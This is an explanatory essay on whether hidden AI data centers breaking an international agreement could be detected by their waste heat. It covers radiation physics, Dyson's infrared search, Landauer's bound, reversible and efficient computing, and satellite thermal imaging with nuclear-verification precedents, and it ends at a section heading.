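# Detecting hidden large-scale computing by its waste heat, from Earth orbit to other stars

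## Why a computer's heat might give it away

Waste heat is the heat a machine must shed to keep running. A computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Warm objects give off infrared light, whose wavelengths are too long for the eye to see, and satellites and telescopes can measure that light from a great distance. Since the 1980s, astronomers have searched infrared surveys of the sky for signs of enormous alien machines around other stars. Now suppose states agreed to restrict large-scale AI computing and somebody carried on in secret. Could a verifier, meaning whoever checks that the parties keep the agreement, find the hidden project from far away by its heat alone?

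Whether a computer's heat gives it away depends mostly on how much power it uses and how far away it is. The same few rules of physics apply to a cluster of chips in a warehouse and a machine that runs on the whole output of a star, even though their power differs by a factor of more than 10^18.

### The need to find undeclared computing

Most proposals for agreements on advanced AI work by controlling hardware, because training a leading AI model takes many specialized chips running together for months. Their combined computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, defines one H100-equivalent in its guide *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* as the peak performance of one H100, an AI chip from Nvidia. The company xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know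 about AI data centers*.

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center that its owner has declared. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the verifier must also establish that no one has hidden AI data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Even a perfect inspection of declared sites would do little to reassure a state that suspects its rival of training models somewhere else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell if the others comply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had already discussed "undeclared data centers" and suggested looking for them with national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own satellites and other sensors.

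*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further investigation would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would draw 1 to 1.5 gigawatts (GW), as much as the biggest data centers of 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other parts of verification, because a violation will need fewer chips as AI methods improve, and a small site looks much like any other building.

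Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory onward rather than depend on finding buildings, because the supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Tracking is probably the right first line of defense, but it cannot recover chips that vanished before it began, and it does nothing about a party with its own chip factory outside the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, rates sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide. The commentary still calls it a significant challenge to give the parties justified confidence that none of them is running a secret project on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues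 consider satellite images a less robust supplement to on-site devices, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

All this assumes that the computers are on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) lists several plans to put them in orbit, including SpaceX's request to the US communications regulator to operate up to a million data-center satellites. Forethought doubts that orbital sites will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could take much of the new construction during the 2030s. Verifiers would then lose many of their usual clues, because an orbiting computer has no grid connection, no building permit and no staff on site who might talk. National Law Review points out that every major framework for governing AI depends on auditors being able to inspect the system, and they cannot reach one in orbit. Jurisdiction is also less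 clear. The Space Review notes that no nation can claim Earth orbit under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, although the treaty requires states to authorize and supervise private operations there, according to Project DISCO, an industry blog.

Waste heat is a better clue in space than on the ground, where an operator can release it into the air, a river or the sea. A machine in a vacuum has to radiate its heat as infrared light or, for a limited time, store it in material it carries.

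### Where the electricity goes

Energy conservation makes the bookkeeping for a computer short:

power in = heat out + power that signals carry away + rate at which energy builds up inside

The last term is close to zero for a machine that runs steadily. A finished calculation stores no energy, and a drive full of model weights holds practically no more than a blank one. Signals carry away very little. The laser at the end of an optical fiber emits about a milliwatt, so ten thousand outgoing fibers would remove about 10 watts from a site that draws 150 million. The rest becomes heat, including the energy in fan noise and in any light that the walls absorb. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore use one figure, 10 megawatts (MW), for both the electricity draw and the heat load of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. By contrast, much of the energy used by an aluminum smelter, which can draw as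 much power as a large data center, leaves the site as chemical energy in the metal.

Cooling equipment moves this heat without reducing it. In the data centers that Epoch AI describes, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and transfers it to a water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outside, a chiller releases the heat to the air, either directly or by evaporating water in a cooling tower. The electricity that runs the chiller also becomes heat, so the site gives off more heat than its computers produce. More efficient chips do more work per unit of energy, up to a theoretical limit called the Landauer bound, but a machine that draws a gigawatt of power still has to release all of it as heat.

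### Radiation, color and distance

Physicists describe thermal radiation with an idealized object, the blackbody, whose infrared brightness and color depend only on its temperature. A good radiator, the surface from which a machine in space sheds its heat, comes close to it. The total power P that a blackbody radiates is

P = σAT⁴

where A is its surface area, T its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K, which is 27 °C, each square meter gives off about 459 watts. Shedding 1 GW therefore takes about 2.2 square kilometers of radiating surface, or panels of half that size if both faces radiate to empty space. Areas like these help explain why Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, reports doubts about cooling large data centers in orbit. Forethought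 is more relaxed, and puts thermal hardware at 2 to 5% of total cost if lightweight radiators perform as hoped, though nobody has yet flown such radiators at the necessary scale.

Radiated power per unit area rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator at 600 K needs only a sixteenth of the area of one at 300 K, or about 0.14 square kilometers for the same gigawatt. Present chips can't supply heat at that temperature without a heat pump. They slow down automatically at around 83 to 85 °C, which Forethought estimates limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60 °C.

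Temperature also sets the wavelength at which an object shines most strongly. For a blackbody, this peak wavelength is 2,898 micrometers divided by the temperature in kelvins, so hotter objects peak at shorter wavelengths. The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, peaks at 0.5 micrometers, in visible light. A radiator at 20 °C peaks at 9.9 micrometers and one at 60 °C peaks at 8.7 micrometers, both in the infrared. A verifier therefore knows roughly where in the infrared to look for a computer built from today's chips, but soil, rooftops and sunlit rocks shine there too.

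Then the light has to cross the distance. If a source radiates equally in all directions, its power at distance d has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the flux, the power that reaches each square meter of a telescope, is

F = P / 4πd²

Doubling the distance cuts the flux to a quarter. Distances within the solar system are usually given in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometers. Distances between stars are given in parsecs, where one parsec is 3.26 light-years, or about 206,000 AU. A one-gigawatt source delivers 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per square meter at 1 AU. At one parsec, which is closer than the nearest star beyond the Sun, it delivers 8.4 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square meter, lower by a factor of 43 billion.

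Telescopes measure light in limited bands of the spectrum, so astronomers usually quote flux density, the power received per unit area and per unit of frequency. Its unit is the jansky (Jy), 10⁻²⁶ watts per square meter per hertz. A 1 GW radiator at 300 K has a flux density at 10 micrometers of about 0.008 Jy from 1 AU away and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ Jy from one parsec away.

### From a cluster of chips to a star

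A scale of power use can sensibly start with a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that the chips alone draw about 70 MW, and that servers and network switches bring the total to about 150 MW. (Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip would give 100 MW.) A cluster of this size set the world record for computing capacity at a single site in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months.

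The largest AI data center by power in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI multiplies the hardware's power by about 1.2 to estimate the whole facility's, which gives roughly 1.2 GW for New Carlisle. These are estimates of capacity, so the site may use less power, and Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

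Humans use about 2 × 10¹³ watts in total, much more than the data centers do. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The table shows the surface area needed to radiate each amount of power at 300 K. Its last column gives the distance at which that radiation would look as faint as 1 GW does from 1 AU.

| Source | Power (watts) | Surface needed at 300 K | Distance for equal faintness |
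|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s with supporting equipment | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 0.33 km² | 0.39 AU |
| New Carlisle, whole facility | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 2.7 km² | 1.1 AU |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 44,000 km² | 140 AU |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁸ km² | 11,000 AU |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ km² | 3,000 parsecs |

Flux falls with the square of distance, so a source ten times as far away has to be a hundred times as powerful to look equally bright. The nearest star is about 268,000 AU away. At that distance, all the heat humanity produces would look more than three million times fainter than a single gigawatt at 1 AU. To stand out as clearly as that gigawatt, a computer around even the nearest star would have to capture about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts of starlight, hundreds of times what the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

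### Dyson's proposal

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for machines on that scale. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had recently suggested listening for radio signals from other civilizations, which works only if someone is transmitting. Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recounts that Dyson wanted to allow for a civilization with no interest in communicating, so he chose to look for waste heat.

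In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Dyson calculated that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years, which is short compared with a star's lifetime. Humanity used roughly 10¹³ watts in his day, so a trillionfold increase would bring its power use to about one-fortieth of the Sun's total output. To see whether there was enough material to catch that much light, he calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three meters thick. Taking the planet apart would need as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.

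Such a layer would absorb the starlight and, whatever its inhabitants did with the energy, eventually radiate all of it as heat. The radiation law above gives a temperature of about 277 K, within Dyson's range of 200 to 300 K. From outside, the star would look like a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit or larger, just as luminous as before but shining at around 10 micrometers instead of in visible light. The Earth's atmosphere lets through light between 8 and 12 micrometers, so telescopes on the ground could begin the search. Dyson thought the instruments of the time probably couldn't scan the entire sky, so he suggested starting with visible stars that gave off too much light near 10 micrometers. Astronomers now call this an infrared excess, and a civilization that had covered only part of its star would produce one.

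The growth argument is the speculative part, and Dyson himself later described the idea as "a little joke". The physics requires far fewer assumptions. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, relates that Dyson replied to letters about the paper by explaining that he had in mind a loose swarm of separately orbiting objects, since a solid shell was mechanically impossible. He also explained that the infrared emission did not depend on how or why anyone built it. The heat would look much the same whether the swarm housed people or computers. Dyson added that an infrared excess around a nearby star "would not by itself imply that extraterrestrial intelligence had been found".

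## How much heat a computation must release

The heat a computation releases depends on the hardware that runs it. A training run that heats a site of 100,000 chips today would release less heat on more efficient machines, leaving less for a verifier to detect. Physics sets a minimum on the heat from ordinary computers, because they constantly discard information and discarding it releases heat.

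### The Landauer bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that a computer must release some heat whenever it discards information. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill, where the left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1.

Suppose the machine has to reset the bit to 1. If the particle is known to be on the left, a push can take it over the hill, and a brake on the far side can recover all the energy. If the particle is already on the right, nothing needs to be done. But a computer applies the same procedure whatever the data. Landauer showed that no single push can bring a frictionless particle to rest on the right from both starting points, because the laws of mechanics work equally well backward and the reversed process would have to lead from one starting point to two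 different outcomes. Friction makes the reset easy but produces heat.

The minimum amount of heat follows from counting states. The entropy of a system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the reset, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has W = 2 and an entropy of k ln 2. Afterward it is certainly 1, so W = 1 and the entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

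Q ≥ kT ln 2

This limit, called the Landauer bound, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K and 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit at 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space.

The same reasoning applies to every operation whose inputs cannot be worked out from its outputs. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random and the machine keeps no copy of them, the gate discards about 1.2 bits on average and must release at least 1.2 times kT ln 2 of heat.

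Landauer's argument has had persistent critics. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett (2011) gives most credit to John Earman and John Norton's objection that the bound adds nothing independent to the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett largely agrees, but thinks the bound is still useful for explaining where a computer's unavoidable heat comes from. The dependence is reassuring for a verifier, because a machine that beat the bound would also break the second law.

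Orly Shenker objected that the bits in a real computer aren't random. The program and its input determine them all, so each reset takes just one actual state to one other, and perhaps it need not release any heat. Bennett replied that the resetting mechanism still has to work for either value. At some point it lets the particle spread into both valleys without extracting work from the expansion, and then it does work to squeeze the particle back into one. He concluded from Shenker's point that a programmer who knows the starting state can rewrite the calculation so that it never erases anything.

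### Measuring the heat of one bit

The bound went untested for about fifty years because nobody could measure 10⁻²¹ joules of heat directly. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's movements and the forces acting on it. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first test. The experimenters suspended a silica bead two micrometers across in a cell of water. They switched a laser beam between two spots about a micrometer apart, 10,000 times a second, so that the bead in effect sat in one of two wells. To erase the bit stored in the bead's position, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells. They then moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead toward the chosen side, and turned the laser up again.

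The slower the team dragged the bead, the less heat it released. Extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure, their measurements gave 0.72 kT, compared with the 0.693 kT that theory predicts. But the bead ended up in the wrong well in at least 5% of runs, so they had to estimate the heat of a complete erasure from the successful runs.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, had already removed this weakness and added a control. A camera followed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers across, and every 10 milliseconds a computer adjusted the voltages that pushed the particle so that it moved as if in a landscape with two wells. A barrier of 13 kT kept it from hopping between the wells by chance. For an erasure, the computer lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. In the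 control, it moved the barrier in the same way but left out the tilt, so the particle was equally likely to end in either well and no information was lost. For very slow cycles, the erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of energy and the control required 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

The control is the best evidence that the energy is needed because information is lost. Handling the particle in much the same way took almost no energy when both outcomes remained possible.

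The average did not fall below the bound, but single cycles often did, because random jostling by the water sometimes does part of the work. A review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), describes an experiment that used two unequal wells to erase a bit with less than kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer had set aside the case in which the states for 0 and 1 differ in entropy. That difference accounts for the energy saved, and the machine has to supply the same amount when it uses the bit again.

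### Why refrigeration does not help

The bound is proportional to temperature, but running a chip colder than its surroundings doesn't get around it. At 3 K, erasing a bit releases as little as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundredth of the minimum at 300 K. If the surroundings are at 300 K, though, that heat won't flow into them unaided, so a refrigerator that needs power of its own has to pump it there.

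An ideal refrigerator that takes heat Q from a chip at temperature T₁ and delivers it to a sink at temperature T₂ needs an amount of work equal to Q(T₂ − T₁)/T₁. The sink receives the original heat plus this work:

Q + Q(T₂ − T₁)/T₁ = Q × T₂/T₁

For one bit, Q is kT₁ ln 2, so the total is kT₂ ln 2, whatever the chip's temperature. In the example, the refrigerator uses 99 joules of work for every joule it removes from the chip, and the sink receives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the same as if the chip had run at 300 K. Real refrigerators need more work. According to *Landauer vs. Nernst* (2021), even an ideal cooling machine exceeds the Landauer limit if it runs on heat from a source at finite temperature instead of on work.

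The bound therefore depends on the temperature of whatever finally receives the heat. For a machine in space, this is roughly the temperature of its radiator. A colder radiator lowers the bound but needs far more area for each watt.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a computer could erase data without heating its surroundings. They were responding to a suggestion that alien civilizations might be waiting for the universe to cool so that they could do more computing per joule. The second law requires only that the entropy go somewhere, and heating the surroundings is just the usual way to get rid of it. A machine could instead transfer its entropy to a store of ordered matter, using up one bit of order for each bit of data erased. A hidden project could in principle use such a store without warming anything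 outside. However, putting the store in order beforehand normally takes work and releases heat somewhere else. The store also wouldn't reduce the heat from other losses, which account for nearly all the heat that present chips release.

### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer, which never loses information, would not have to release the minimum heat set by the Landauer bound at every step. Landauer had considered a machine that kept everything it would normally discard, but he thought this only postponed the heat release, because the machine's memory would fill up with intermediate results that it would eventually have to clear.

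Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the memory without erasing information. The machine runs the program and records enough at each step to undo that step later. It copies the answer into blank memory, which loses no information. Then it runs the program backward, clearing the record as it undoes each step, until only the original input and the copied answer remain.

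This takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary program and can take an enormous amount of memory. Recording one bit for each of 10²⁷ steps would fill 125 trillion terabytes. Bennett proposed splitting the job into segments and undoing each one before the next begins, so the machine keeps only the intermediate states between segments. To clear those as well, it must run the whole sequence in reverse, so it performs every original step twice forward and twice backward in total. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that one of Bennett's schemes achieves the lowest possible product of time and memory for general programs, and warns that the practical value of reversible computing depends heavily on this overhead.

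Reversible programs also need special circuits. An ordinary chip changes a voltage abruptly and loses the stored energy in the resistance of its wiring. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply. If the circuit has resistance R and capacitance C, and takes a time t much longer than RC to reach the voltage V, it loses about

E ≈ (RC/t) × CV²

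*Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) explains that the loss goes to zero only as the switching time grows without limit. At half the speed, each operation releases half the heat, but the operator needs twice as many chips to finish on the same date. A hidden project might have to get those extra chips past a verifier who tracks them. In practice, there is also a speed that minimizes heat, because transistors always leak a little current and a slower calculation leaks for longer.

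Errors also limit how little heat a computer can release. Thermal noise will occasionally flip a bit in any real machine, and correcting the error produces unwanted information that the machine must eventually erase. A reversible computer would therefore still release some heat, at a rate that depends on how often errors occur. Bennett wrote in 2011 that the thermodynamics of error correction appeared to be "in its infancy".

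Even so, the principle has some experimental support. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing information and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. Michael Frank, who built adiabatic processors with Thomas Knight at MIT in the 1990s, argued in *Back to the Future* (2018) that reversible machines could eventually be "many orders of magnitude" more efficient than any conventional computer. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) is much more skeptical. Wires and the amplifiers along them use 30 to 60% of a conventional chip's energy, although they carry signals without destroying information. Reversible logic gates alone would not reduce this loss, so the designer would also have to charge the wires slowly.

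The hardware is still far from Frank's estimate. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* reports that earlier adiabatic circuits cut energy use by a factor of about 5 in measurements and 10 in simulations, but only for small circuits. Vaire Computing, the London company where Frank now works, said in May 2025 that early tests of its components suggested they could halve the electricity used for many computations. Kahn (2025), reporting the claim for Fortune, noted that nobody had independently verified it. In August 2025 the company tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

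Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports the company's "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor compares an ordinary circuit's energy use with Vaire's, these are savings of 44% and 29%, which would explain why the early claim was higher than the later test result. The chip's logic is simple. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had focused mostly on the power supply, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance.

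Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Adiabatic chips are slow, and packing them closely together to compensate raises the cost. Vaire wrote on its website in September 2026 that it believed all computation would be reversible in 15 years. A 30% saving across a whole site would only reduce 130 MW to 91 MW, which would do very little to hide it.

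### How far ordinary chips can improve

Conventional chips can still become much more efficient without reversible logic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much improvement is still possible in CMOS, the technology used in nearly all current processors. It adds up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and charge its wires for each arithmetic operation.

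A transistor can't work reliably at kT ln 2, because thermal noise would flip it too often, so Ho and colleagues assumed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They also assumed 30 to 3,000 switches for each operation on 4-bit numbers, and that designers could shorten the wires and run them at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. Their simulation then drew values at random from all these ranges.

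The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so a 1,000-fold improvement is about one standard deviation above the central estimate and has roughly a one-in-six chance of being possible under their model.

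The efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Even then, each 16-bit operation would release about 1.2 million times as much heat as the Landauer bound for a single bit at 300 K. The Landauer bound is therefore a poor guide to how much heat conventional chips will release in the next few decades.

Ho and colleagues call their work a first pass, and it may well be too optimistic because they mainly counted the short wires inside the arithmetic units. In the current hardware they describe, fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than thirty times as much as a 16-bit calculation. But their limit doesn't apply to reversible, analog or optical computers, or to designs that calculate inside the memory.

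### One training run on different hardware

We can see how efficiency affects a heat signal by considering a training run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they reach 40% of that peak. Together they then do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish in about 290 days. We also assume the whole site draws 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which lies between the two estimates given earlier for a cluster of this size. The run therefore draws 130 MW and releases 3.3 × 10¹⁵ joules in total.

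If everything on the site were 207 times as efficient, it could do the same work in the same 290 days on about 630 kilowatts. With a 1,000-fold improvement, it would draw 130 kilowatts. If each operation required 1,000 bit erasures, or 10³⁰ in all, a machine at the Landauer bound would release 2.9 × 10⁹ joules at 300 K, an average of about 115 watts over the run.

The table gives the surface area needed to radiate each amount of heat at 300 K. As before, the last column shows the distance at which the source would look as faint as a 1 GW source at 1 AU.

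| Hardware | Power | Surface needed at 300 K | Distance for equal faintness |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 130 MW | 0.28 km² | 54 million km |
| CMOS at the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 630 kW | 1,400 m² | 3.8 million km |
| 1,000 times as efficient as H100s | 130 kW | 280 m² | 1.7 million km |
| Landauer bound at 300 K | 115 W | 0.25 m² | 51,000 km |

The last row depends heavily on the number of erasures. Ho and colleagues' range for transistor switches, adjusted for 16-bit numbers, is about 480 to 48,000 per operation. If each switch erased one bit, the machine would release between 55 watts and 5.5 kilowatts. Even the higher figure is less than 1/20,000 of the heat the H100s release. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the calculation shows that a very large computation doesn't have to produce much heat, so a search for waste heat could miss one that ran on hardware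 far more efficient than today's.

An operator can also reduce the heat without better hardware. If a new training method reached the same result with a tenth of the operations, the H100s would need only 13 MW over the same 290 days. Using that method on chips that match Ho and colleagues' central estimate would reduce the power to about 63 kW. Scher and Thiergart count this kind of algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying AI agreements. An operator could also spread the original run over eight years instead of 290 days, which would lower its power to 13 MW without any improvement in hardware or methods, although few projects could wait that long.

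So far, however, operators have used efficiency gains to do more computing. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a gain of about a trillionfold, yet computers now use far more electricity than they did in 1946. The power draw of the largest AI sites has also grown about eightfold since September 2024, even though their chips have become more efficient. A secret project trying to keep up with these sites would probably give off as much heat as they do.

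But if a ban holds everyone else back, a project that breaks it may not need to keep up with rivals. It only has to reach a forbidden capability, and the heat this releases will fall as chips and algorithms improve. For the next few years, such a project would still have to use hardware similar to today's, so its heat would remain a fair guide to its size. Over several decades, a verifier could rely on heat only to find an operator who wanted as much computing as its power supply allowed, such as, in the extreme case, one running a machine that used the whole output of a star.

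## What satellites can see of data centers on Earth

A training run on 100,000 H100s would release about 130 MW of heat for most of a year. Several civilian satellites already measure ground temperature, but whether one of them would reveal the site depends less on the amount of heat than on how it leaves the building and how warm the surroundings are.

### How a thermal satellite measures temperature

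A thermal camera records how much infrared light arrives from each patch of ground, or pixel, and software converts this brightness into a temperature. Landsat, the American series of Earth-observing satellites, takes thermal images at wavelengths between 8 and 14 micrometers. The atmosphere is clear to infrared light in this window, and Dyson wanted to use much the same one to observe space from the ground.

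Thermal images are coarse because light spreads as it enters a telescope, and longer wavelengths spread more. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) explain in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* that thermal wavelengths are about 20 times as long as visible ones, so a thermal camera needs an opening 20 times as wide to show the same detail. To make out details of 3.5 meters at a wavelength of 10 micrometers, a camera 700 kilometers up would need a mirror about 2.4 meters across, as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's.

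Civilian thermal cameras have usually had coarser resolution than is technically possible. Landsat-5, launched in 1984, had thermal pixels 120 meters across, and Landsat-7, launched in 1999, had 60-meter pixels. Both could detect temperature differences of 0.5 to 1 °C. ASTER, a US-Japanese instrument also launched in 1999, had 90-meter pixels but could detect differences of 0.2 °C. Spy satellites can probably do much better. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a thermal camera sharing the optics of the best American spy satellites could resolve about 2 meters, so published results may understate what intelligence agencies can see.

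If a hot object is smaller than a pixel, the camera averages it with everything else there. An object that covers a fraction f of the pixel and is hotter than its surroundings by ΔT makes the whole pixel look warmer by about

apparent warming = f × ΔT

Suppose an outdoor chiller covers 30 square meters and is 10 °C warmer than the ground. It raises the average temperature of a 100-meter Landsat-8 pixel by 0.03 °C, which is far too little to notice. A hundred such chillers in the same pixel raise it by 3 °C, which is easy to see. In a 3.5-meter pixel, one chiller is enough to raise the temperature by most of the 10 °C.

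A pixel can also look warm without containing a heat source. Materials differ in emissivity, the share of a blackbody's radiation that they give off, and around 300 K a 1.3% difference in emissivity looks the same as a 1 °C difference in temperature. Sunlight causes more trouble, because by day a dark roof can be much hotter than the field beside it and a pale roof much cooler, whatever is inside. After sunset, concrete and asphalt go on releasing stored heat for hours. Wind cools a heated roof but doesn't change its emissivity, so Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing images from still and windy days.

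Landsat-5, Landsat-7 and ASTER each passed over the same place every 16 days, so any one of them could image a site about 18 times during a 290-day training run, or six times if clouds spoiled two-thirds of its passes. That is probably enough to detect a site that runs day and night.

### The nuclear precedent

Zhang and von Hippel asked whether anyone could use commercial satellite images to confirm that a country had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Reactors have to shed heat whenever they run. Gaseous-diffusion plants, an older kind of enrichment plant, did too. They pumped uranium gas through thousands of stages and turned more than 90% of their electricity into heat.

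The diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 MW, close to the power of the largest AI data centers in 2026. Each of its three main buildings was big enough to fill several Landsat-5 pixels, and vents in the roofs let out hot air from the machinery. The roofs were clearly warmer than their surroundings in a Landsat-5 image from a March morning in 1994. They stood out less in an image from February 1991, probably because of a brisk wind, but that image also showed warm plumes from the cooling towers.

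The table compares Portsmouth with three smaller enrichment plants. The power figure for Almelo follows from its capacity and Zhang and von Hippel's range of energy use for centrifuge plants.

| Plant | Type | Power | Area of main buildings | Result with Landsat-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States | Diffusion | About 1,000 MW | 36 hectares | Hot roofs visible |
| Lanzhou, China | Diffusion | Up to 86 MW | 3.6 hectares | Nothing visible, but the plant may have been off |
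| Almelo, Netherlands | Centrifuge | 2 to 7 MW | 1.4 hectares | No convincing signal |
| Kahuta, Pakistan | Centrifuge | 0.1 to 0.5 MW | About 0.1 hectares | Too small to detect, by calculation |

The Lanzhou plant used almost as much power per square meter as Portsmouth, 2.4 kilowatts compared with 2.6, but its main building was only 60 meters wide, too narrow to fill a 120-meter pixel. The building did not show up in a Landsat-5 image from February 1989. China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987, so the plant may have been idle, but it may also have been running with a signal too weak for the camera to detect. A cluster of roughly 57,000 to 86,000 H100s would draw as much power as the plant, 86 MW.

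Zhang and von Hippel expected Landsat-7 and ASTER to detect a plant like Lanzhou in most weather. They were much less hopeful about detecting centrifuge plants, which need about a tenth as much energy for the same enrichment. The buildings at Kahuta would cover only 5 to 10% of a Landsat-5 pixel and release 150 to 460 watts per square meter, compared with about 70 for an ordinary American office building. An operator might also be able to start and stop a centrifuge plant between satellite passes.

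Where reactors released heat into water, the water was often easier to see than the buildings. Landsat-5 recorded the warm cooling pond at Chernobyl four days before the April 1986 accident, and recorded a different temperature pattern there after the reactors had stopped. At Ozersk in the Urals, Landsat-5 images showed a plume up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of a lake in 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993. All five plutonium reactors at Ozersk had reportedly closed by the end of 1990, so Zhang and von Hippel attributed the later plume to reactors that made tritium. Analysts could tell from the heat that something was running, but they needed other information to identify it.

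Ordinary photographs were sometimes better than thermal images for telling whether a facility was operating. Wet cooling towers usually produce a plume of water droplets that satellites with 1-meter resolution can see. In a photograph of Lanzhou from February 2000, none of the 16 cooling towers had a plume, which Zhang and von Hippel took to mean that the plant was off. This test is less reliable in deserts, where dry air can make the plume very short, so they expected a shutdown of Israel's Dimona reactor to be difficult to verify.

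They concluded that commercial satellites could add confidence that a declared shutdown had happened but could not replace inspections. They also knew where the plants were, while a verifier looking for an undeclared data center has to recognize it among millions of other buildings.

### Looking at the cooling equipment

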